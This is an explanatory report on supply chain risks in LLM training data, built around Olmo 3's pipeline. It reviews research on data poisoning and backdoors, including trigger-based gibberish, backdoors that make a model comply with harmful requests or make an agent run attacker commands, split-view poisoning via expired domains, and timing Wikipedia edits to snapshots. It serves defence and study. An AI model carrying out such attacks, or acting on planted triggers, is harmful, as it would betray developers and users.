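# Supply chain risks in training data collection: hardware, software, people and infrastructure

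## What goes into a training set, and whom does its maker rely on?

A training set is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns its behaviour. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the examples are mostly text, such as web pages, academic papers, computer code and conversations. Developers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a modern training set can contain trillions. Developers gather most of the text from websites they do not own, clean it with software other people wrote, store it on rented machines and pay outside companies to label parts of it.

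Training has two phases. In pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. In post-training, the developer trains it further on much smaller, more carefully chosen sets of instructions, example answers and comparisons between answers, so that it follows requests and behaves as intended.

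A dependency is anything the maker of a training set relies on but does not fully control. It may be hardware (a disk), software (a code library), a person (a contractor who labels images) or infrastructure (a service or network that someone else operates, such as cloud storage). A point of compromise is a place where someone could alter, steal or block the data, or run code on the machines that handle it. One dependency can contain several points of compromise. For example, an attacker could compromise a storage service through staff who have access to the disks or through customers' passwords.

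Most developers publish too little for an outsider to trace these dependencies. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the public documentation of 41 language models, or groups of models, against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining and found an average score of 8.9. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, met 17 criteria, one short of the highest score. Its documentation gives tools and document counts for nearly every step, which makes it a good example to follow, although Ai2 (2026) has since released a newer family, Olmo Hybrid. However, Olmo 3 missed three criteria that its predecessor had met, which covered the amount of computing used for the final training run, the company that supplied the computing power, and the other models that it depends on.

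### One web page on its way into Olmo 3

Suppose that in 2022 a hobbyist publishes a page about repairing bicycle gears. The page's route into Olmo 3 starts with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives large parts of the web and gives the archives away. Its crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, requests the page and saves whatever the hobbyist's server returns at that moment. One archive, from two weeks of crawling in August 2026, contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

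*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 built Dolma 3, the training data for the Olmo 3 model family. Ai2 started from 104 Common Crawl archives, which run from mid-2013 to December 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents. For these pages, Ai2 relies on Common Crawl's copies and never contacts the sites' own servers. For academic PDFs, it ran its own crawler, AI2Bot, which collected 238 million files. Common Crawl pages supply 76% of the tokens in the final pretraining mix, the PDFs 14% and code from GitHub 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

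**Text extraction.** The archived copy of a page is HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, and includes menus and cookie notices. An extractor removes these and keeps the main text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), an earlier effort to build open training sets, compared two extractors, Resiliparse and Trafilatura, with the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies. Models trained on either extractor's output scored at least 2.5 points higher on the project's benchmark than models trained on Common Crawl's files, and Resiliparse ran eight times faster than Trafilatura. Ai2 adopted Resiliparse. Where the DataComp-LM project had already processed an archive, Ai2 reused its text, so another team's machines extracted part of the text in Dolma 3.

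**Filters.** Ai2 first dropped pages whose addresses contained blocklisted words. It then removed pages that were very short or very long, had too many symbols or repeated themselves. The length rules removed 40% of the collection and the symbol rules another 22%. A small classifier made with the free fastText software estimated the probability that each page was in English and rejected anything below 0.65. About 38.7 billion documents remained, 15% of the original. The work took about 1,030 hours on rented Amazon servers and cost about $11,300.

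**Deduplication.** The web is full of copies, and Ai2 removed them in three passes. In the first, it computed a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts, and kept one document per hash. That left 12.8 billion. The second pass looked for near-copies. Software cut each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens and compared the sets of runs, A and B, from two documents:

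similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two documents is the number of runs that both contain, divided by the number that appear in either. Ai2 aimed to find pairs with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, and kept the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster. If another site copies the bicycle page with a new header, the copy can therefore replace the original. A third pass deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, many of them leftover page headers and footers, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

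**Quality and mixing.** Ai2 sorted the remaining web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality grades. It assigned the grades with a second fastText classifier, trained to separate ordinary web text from four public collections of questions, instructions and chatbot conversations, so "quality" here means resemblance to those collections. Ai2 discarded the bottom 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. The final mix holds 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty in the archives.

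Ai2 publishes the cleaned collection on Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. The download page, Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, covers only the web pages and the PDFs. For the other sources, it links to four separate repositories, three of which belong to outside organisations. Hugging Face's research group owns the repositories for code and mathematical web pages, and Together AI, a cloud company, owns the one for arXiv papers. Hugging Face also hosts a mirror of Common Crawl's monthly archives, so dependencies that look separate can share one provider.

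**Loading.** OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* explains that users of Ai2's training program first convert each document into a list of whole numbers, one per token, and write the lists to disk. In the simplest arrangement, the loader joins all documents end to end and cuts the result into equal pieces. Olmo 3's pretraining used pieces of 8,192 tokens, so the bicycle page might share a piece with a court ruling. The number files can be on a local disk or at a web address, according to OLMo-core's *data.numpy_dataset*, and the loader keeps working files, such as the shuffled order of the pieces, in a folder that several training runs may share. The program also computes a fingerprint of the dataset to detect changes when training resumes from a saved state. Users who mean to switch data can turn off that check.

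For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the pieces went to a cluster of up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. The run took about 56 days from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million. Filtering the web pages again would cost a tiny fraction of that, so it is far better for a developer to discover tampered data before training than afterwards.

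### Preference data and sensor data

Preference data records which of two or more answers a person judged better, and developers use it in post-training. Collecting it takes fewer steps but involves more people. A developer typically hires a data vendor, a company that produces, labels or manages training data for AI developers. The vendor recruits annotators, who label, rank or write the examples. An annotator logs in to a labelling website, reads a prompt and two answers from a model, and marks the better one. Reviewers check a sample of the work, and the vendor delivers a file through a cloud storage account. The developer then trains the model to favour the kind of answer the annotators chose, sometimes using a second model that scores answers.

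This route relies mainly on written instructions, reviewers and spot checks for screening, and involves no crawler or archive of billions of pages. The sets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus, so each record matters more, and an attacker can reverse a judgement by changing one field without altering the text. Some developers now generate part of their comparisons with AI models, which replaces reliance on annotators with reliance on another company's model.

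Images and sound can also come from the web, but a maker of driverless cars or medical scanners usually records its own. In a camera, a sensor turns light into electrical signals, and a converter turns those into numbers. Firmware, the software built into the device, then corrects the colours, compresses the picture and adds the time and place. The device writes the file to a memory card or disk, and someone uploads it or ships the disk to a data centre. Annotators outline pedestrians or transcribe speech. A manifest, a file that lists the items of a dataset, often with their labels and locations, links each recording to its label.

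Hardware matters earlier on this route than on the others, because a faulty or tampered-with sensor makes the record wrong from the start. Often there is no second recording of the same scene to check it against.

### Bad data through the front door, or control of the machine

Someone who wants to harm the model can supply bad data through the normal route, by publishing a web page, posting a comment or taking a job as an annotator. They can also take over a machine or account that handles the data, for instance with a stolen password or malicious code in a library that the pipeline loads.

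An attacker can supply bad data without breaking into anything, but the data has to get past every stage above, and different parties control those stages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that site owners decide whether strangers can post on a page, crawl operators and developers control what the crawler captures, and developers run the filters. They estimated how likely comments that an attacker posts on other people's pages are to get through. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with invented question-and-answer pairs, then ran the copies through Resiliparse and the Dolma 3 filters.

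| Condition | Share that meets it |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page then passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| It then passes the English filters | 40.4% |
| It then passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All of the above | 0.13% |

The final figure is the product of the others and applies to a page picked at random. An attacker who posted only on pages with a comment system would do much better, since about 4% of planted comments survive from that point on. The real rate could also be lower, because the team worked on saved copies and so did not account for moderators who delete spam before a crawler arrives, or for sites that require a login. Planting text through programmatic advertisements failed altogether, because the crawl's page text does not include the text of those advertisements. Comments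 that survive can influence a model, since small models trained on such text in the team's tests leaned towards the planted opinion.

Control of a machine or account removes most of these obstacles. Someone who can write to the token files after filtering can bypass the filters, choose the exact wording and quantity of what they add, and delete or relabel other people's data. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of the chip maker Intel (2025), likewise distinguishes the ability to contribute to an asset from the ability to change it at will. It adds that full control of one component usually gives weaker control of the whole. For example, an attacker who can rewrite a software tool's description only contributes to the prompt that includes it. By the same reasoning, someone who owns a website can only contribute to Dolma 3, while someone with write access to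 the finished files can change the whole dataset.

The two can also combine. An attacker might break into a popular website and plant text that Common Crawl then collects in its normal crawl.

### Theft, alteration and interruption

Theft means copying or reading data without permission. Alteration means adding, changing or removing records without authorisation. Interruption means that the data, or a service needed to handle it, becomes unavailable. Security specialists call these threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability respectively. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide breaches of confidentiality more finely, from reading an entire dataset to observing only how often someone uses it.

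Only altering the training data changes the model directly, because training is a calculation on the tokens that the loader delivers. Theft can expose the people whose details are in the data or give a competitor expensive work, but it does not change the model. An interruption delays or stops training. Deliberately changing tokens or labels to alter how the trained model behaves is called data poisoning.

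Theft and interruption can still affect the model indirectly. A thief who learns a developer's private filter thresholds can write text that passes them. A developer who loses a source may fall back on an old snapshot, a copy of the source fixed at one moment, or on a less careful supplier. If an attacker blocks access to only some pages and the developer trains on the rest without noticing, the training set and the model both change even though nobody has edited any records.

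### The dependencies, stage by stage

The entries for the web route follow Olmo 3 where its documentation names a tool or service. The other entries are typical cases.

| Stage | Hardware | Software | People | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Web server that returns the page | Common Crawl's crawler | Website owner | Domain name system, which directs the crawler to the server |
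| Text extraction | Processors that parse the HTML | Resiliparse | Volunteers who maintain Resiliparse | Common Crawl's download service, which hosts the DataComp-LM text |
| Rule-based filters | Rented Amazon server | Filter scripts | Compilers of the address blocklists | Amazon's cloud |
| Language and quality filters | Memory that holds the classifier | fastText | Chatbot users whose conversations helped to train the quality classifier | Hugging Face, which hosts that classifier |
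| Deduplication | Disks that hold the hashes | Duplodocus, Ai2's deduplication tool | Engineers who set the similarity threshold | GitHub, which hosts Duplodocus |
| Storage | Disks in a data centre | Hugging Face's `datasets` library | Account holders with write access | Hugging Face's hosting service |
| Loading | Nvidia H100 processors | OLMo-core | Engineer who lists the files to load | Network inside the training cluster |
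| Preference data | Annotator's laptop | Labelling website | Annotator | Vendor's cloud storage account |
| Sensor data | Camera | Camera firmware | Technician who installs the camera | Mobile network that carries the upload |

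## How much altered data does it take to change a model, and has it happened?

Researchers have planted a simple hidden behaviour in language models with as few as 250 documents, even when the training set held hundreds of billions of tokens. More complicated behaviours have taken far more documents. In these experiments, the researchers put the documents directly into the training data. The evidence that anyone has poisoned a widely used model is much weaker.

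Most of the experiments concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase.

### How a few examples can plant a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the examples in the training set more probable. Suppose a rare phrase appears only in an attacker's documents, and nonsense always follows it. The model can learn to produce nonsense after the phrase, and nothing in the clean data counteracts this. Because the model does no worse on ordinary text, which is what a developer's tests consist of, its scores stay the same.

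*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares mislabeling with backdoors on simple image classifiers, programs that sort pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. Mislabeling ordinary pictures visibly lowered the classifiers' accuracy. Backdoors worked on 96.7% to 100% of the test pictures that carried the trigger, and usually left accuracy on other pictures almost unchanged. For the clothing classifier, the largest loss of accuracy on those other pictures was 3.3 percentage points, with 20% of the training data poisoned.

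Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered unrelated questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German answers.

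Their explanation is a simple regression. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the poisoned examples fix only the sum of two weights:

w(task) + w(trigger) = strength of the behaviour

Without other examples, training links the behaviour mostly to the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the behaviour, push the task's weight, w(task), towards zero, so more of the weight shifts to the trigger. The behaviour then appears on unrelated questions that contain the trigger, since the trigger is all they share with the training data.

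The lists of numbers are an unusual case, because this kind of hidden transfer requires both copies to start from the same model. However, Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a digit classifier. When trained on 500 mislabelled digits that carried a white patch, the classifier misread 9.8% of patched test digits from other classes. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the classifier misread 60.5%. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears in the full mix.

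### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more data, so an attacker would need to control more documents to reach the same percentage, and poisoning a very large model looked impractical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

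The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, training set size and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72.

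Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To measure this, the team compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled output.

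With 100 poisoned documents the backdoor did not take hold. With 250 it did at every size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the 600-million-parameter one, yet its backdoor was about as strong. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest training set:

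250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An attacker who needed a fixed 0.1% share of the training data would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, which is roughly 600 times as much.

Souly and colleagues then tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save computing, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of these examples into the same training step made them less effective. The team guesses that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean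 one on each of eight standard tests.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, a common form of post-training. The team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The team also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

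In curves fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. This double logarithm rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The team notes that other formulas could fit the same points. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered more than dataset size. When the team cut it to a sixteenth on the smallest dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

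### Ordinary quality depends on the share

A developer might also worry about poison that makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured that harm. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on clean text mixed with dialogues in which a trigger led to gibberish or to French. They then tested the models on clean text and compared each one with an unpoisoned twin. If ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

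Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a shows how quickly the harm shrinks as the poisoned share ε falls. Standard theory predicts an exponent of 2, so halving the share would cut the harm to a quarter. In this theory, a fully trained model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley of error. A little poison moves it sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and the error rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and length of training.

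Halder and colleagues explain this using data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. They exactly solved a simplified case where the chance that an example's magnitude exceeds t is t^(−q), and the learner clips extreme values at the level that minimises the total harm. If ε is the amount of poison, the harm is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)) when there are few examples for each thing to be learned, and to ε^(2−2/q) when there are many. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison to a hundredth reduces the harm tenfold with few examples and a hundredfold with many. A single poisoned example can dominate whatever it affects unless there are enough clean examples to outweigh it.

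The two studies suggest that a single safe percentage of altered data for every model is unlikely. The number of altered documents mattered more to a backdoor than their percentage did. The same percentage also harmed ordinary quality by different amounts, depending on the model and the stage of training. The power law is consistent with the unchanged test scores in the Pythia experiment, since the harm should shrink towards zero as the share of altered data does.

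Halder and colleagues did not measure how often the trigger worked, so their theory does not test the 250-document result. Their exact results hold for the simplified case, and applying them to language models requires further assumptions. They also warn that the law may not hold when the share of altered data is very small, as it is in the 250-document attack.

### Harder behaviours need more

Gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to implant, because the model only has to stop making sense. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a harder and more dangerous behaviour, running a program of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to train them as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

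They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string of characters that never occurs in normal text, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was ordinary text that could already be on the victim's machine. About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. The team ran each agent on every prompt 32 times and counted the attack as a success if the harmful command appeared at least once.

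| Parameters | Success with ordinary-text trigger | Success with rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts after training with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish. That figure comes from a single run with the rare string. The number of documents needed therefore depends heavily on the behaviour and the trigger, and 250 should not be read as a general threshold. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

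Fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to make models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The poisoning had almost no effect on prompts without the trigger. Souly and colleagues found a similar result for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors in how a model uses software tools, with 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack needed many more of them. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and working backdoors became common only from about 1,000.

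*Poisoning the Genome* (2026) tested backdoors in models that learn from DNA sequences, with results less favourable to attackers. No trigger had a detectable effect until poison made up about 0.35% of the data seen so far. For one trigger in the model Evo 2, the success rate rose from 2% at that point to 100% at 0.69%. The experiment steadily increased both the number and the share of poisoned sequences during training, so it is hard to say which one mattered.

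### Larger models and later training

The largest language model that these teams trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion, and the leading commercial models are larger than that. The limited evidence suggests that size does not protect a model. Hu and colleagues gave all three model sizes the same amounts of data and poison, and the largest was the most vulnerable. It is unknown whether that trend continues at the scale of the leading models.

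The attacker must also get the documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues measured a survival rate of about 4% on pages with comment systems. If planted comments survived at that rate, someone would have to post more than 6,000 to get 250 into the training set. Random gibberish would probably survive less often, because a quality filter can detect it.

Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the German backdoor slowly faded. They also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the same approach reduced it to almost zero in Pythia.

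The agents in the later experiment kept their backdoor through three stages of clean post-training. Hu and colleagues trained them first on example answers, then on preference data and finally on tasks with checkable results. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

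A likely reason for the difference is that only the imitation safety training directly opposed the hidden behaviour, by rewarding English where the backdoor produced German. The agents were trained to use commands, and nothing in that training contradicted the rule they had learned about the trigger. The agents' case is probably more realistic, because in practice a developer does not know which behaviour to train against. Clean post-training is worth doing, but it does not reliably remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data.

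### Reports of poisoning outside the laboratory

An early public case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because users had provoked it into posting offensive messages, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts. Tay shows that strangers can spoil a system that takes in what they write, but its users did this in live conversation, without altering a dataset that Microsoft had already collected.

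Official guidance suggests that poisoning is now common. In its guide *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, cites 2025 research, which it does not name, that found around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning.

The figure almost certainly comes from a survey by IO, a company that sells software for managing security and compliance. On 17 September 2025, a few weeks before the Australian guide appeared, IO (2025) announced that one in four organisations had suffered data poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* repeated the claim and gave the figure as 26%.

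*The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) describes a survey by the market research firm Censuswide of 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US. When asked which types of security incident their business had experienced in the past 12 months, 26% chose AI data poisoning.

The survey is weak evidence of how often poisoning happens, because it relies on respondents' own judgement and backdoors are designed to go unnoticed. More respondents reported data poisoning than ransomware (19%), even though ransomware is harder to miss, since the attacker has to contact the victim to demand payment. Many businesses also only use AI products that others have built, so they have no training data of their own to poison.

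Other answers in the survey also look too high. According to Muncaster, 71% of respondents' organisations had been fined for a data breach or for breaking data protection rules within the year, and 30% had received a fine of more than £250,000. If respondents answered that question loosely, they may have answered the one about poisoning loosely too. The survey still shows that about a quarter of these security workers believed, or were willing to say, that their organisation had suffered a poisoning attack.

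The Australian Signals Directorate also says joint reporting has confirmed that hostile actors are already poisoning training data. That would be stronger evidence than a survey, but the guide describes no incident that shows how much data the attackers changed or whether any model behaved differently as a result.

### The Pravda network

The best-known possible case is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a group of websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had warned in February 2025 that the sites appeared to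 be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. The project named the tactic "LLM grooming".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* takes this result as a sign that the network's articles have entered the training data of major chatbots.

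The test does not establish that the model learned the false claim in training, because many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. A false article can affect such an answer even if the model never trained on it. Removing the article from the search results would then solve the problem, but it would not remove a claim the model had learned in training.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that chatbots tend to cite Kremlin-linked sites when few reliable sources cover a subject. They think these gaps, known as data voids, explain the problem better than deliberate manipulation does. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred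 to Kremlin-linked sites.

The two tests used different questions, so the gap between a third and 5% does not show that either is wrong. NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to promote, which makes repetition more likely. The second test was small and was presented as preliminary. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats data voids and deliberate grooming as separate causes that can both contribute. Neither figure separates what a model learned in training from what it found by searching.

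The laboratory results do not settle the matter either, even though 3.6 million articles is far more than 250. A rare trigger has no competition in the clean data, whereas a false claim about a well-reported event competes with many accurate accounts. A claim about something obscure meets little competition in either training data or search results, so a data void could help propaganda through both. To separate the two effects, researchers could question the same models with web search switched off, or train two copies of a model, one with the network's articles and one without.

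Some developers already exclude suspect sources as a precaution. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains from the training data, along with other sites under EU sanctions, and filtered the remaining Russian-language text by topic.

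## Who controls what a web crawler receives?

A crawler saves whatever the server returns when it requests a page. Whoever owns the domain at that moment has the most control over the copy, but anyone who can post on the page or who carries the traffic also has some. Researchers have shown that an outsider could gain this control for little money. However, the clearest case of deliberately misleading pages reaching a released training set involves a website that generated junk pages to trap crawlers.

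### Datasets published as lists of addresses

Some image datasets contain links to images instead of the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy problems make it hard to distribute copies. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset has to download the images from the original websites.

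The list stays the same after publication, but the images behind it can change. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. They named the attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its later users see different things at the same address. It works like this:

1. The maker's crawler finds a picture of an apple and records its address with the caption "a red apple".
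2. The website's owner stops paying for the domain name, and the registration lapses.
3. Someone else buys the name and sets up a server that returns a different picture at the old address.
4. A developer downloads the dataset and stores the new picture with the caption "a red apple".

The list is public, so the buyer can look for lapsed domains with captions that suit their purpose, though they cannot change the captions or add addresses. They do not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every later download fetches their picture. Encrypted connections do not prevent this, because a certificate only shows that the server belongs to the current holder of the domain. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for the domains they bought.

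The team examined ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired if it was missing from the domain name system in both May and August 2022, and as available to buy if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains that speculators were reselling. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, cost less than $60 a year.

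The table shows five of the ten datasets. The shares for $1,000 are minimums at 2023 prices.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | 0.61% | at least 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | at least 5 |
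| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | at least 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but a new one can be vulnerable too. When Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release, an attacker could already have bought expired domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the domains had expired during that time.

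The attack only works if people still download the images. To find out whether they do, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled from that dataset and at least half of its requests were for those images. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received altered data.

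They then tested on their own machines whether such images would change a model. They trained a model that matches images with captions on LAION-400M, after replacing some images from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. For example, to make the model mistake an unrelated picture for an apple, they paired that picture with 1,000 captions that mentioned apples, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack worked for six of ten pictures. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion flag harmless pictures as explicit, and succeeded with nine of ten.

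Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC-3M, they found one domain with both a new owner and changed images. It belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. Anyone who downloaded the dataset after that could have stored advertisements under the old captions, although nobody seems to have intended this. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed at least slightly by August 2022. The team checked a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious, but they could have missed a small attack by checking so few.

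### What the makers of these datasets have changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset makers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, computed when the image was collected, so that downloaders can discard any image that no longer matches. After the researchers contacted the makers, six of the ten datasets added hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the free program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

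The check is optional, and it can remove well over half of the images that are still available. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, and resizing or recompressing an image is enough to change its hash.

FaceScrub and PubFig, two old collections of faces, had hashes long before this work, but few people used them. The researchers looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one that could check the hashes. COYO-700M has a kind of hash that ignores small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a picture to match it. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the researchers had published their warning, had no hashes. The $60 price is out of date, but the attack should still work on anyone who downloads from an old list without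 checking.

Text collections such as Dolma 3 avoid this problem because they contain the text itself. Someone who buys the bicycle hobbyist's domain today can influence later crawls but cannot change the copy that Common Crawl saved in 2022.

### Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. A false edit made at a random moment is therefore unlikely to be on the page when someone copies it. However, Wikipedia asks users not to crawl its live site and offers complete snapshots instead. If an attacker knows when the snapshot program will reach an article, they can edit it just beforehand. The snapshot will still contain the edit even if a moderator reverts it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

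When they studied the process in 2022, English Wikipedia took a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, and each copied its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. The whole job took nearly a day. Start times were public and the pace hardly changed between snapshots, so the previous snapshot gave a good prediction for the next:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of the last snapshot)

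If the last snapshot reached an article nine hours after starting, the next one would probably take about nine hours to reach it too.

Wikipedia did not publish when it copied each article, but the researchers could work it out from the edit history. If a snapshot contains an edit from 14:00 but not one from 16:00, the program must have copied the article between those times. Edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the interval, since the program copied articles in order. The estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Using them to predict copying times in the next snapshot added an error of up to about 30 minutes in most cases, so an attacker could get within about an hour of the right time.

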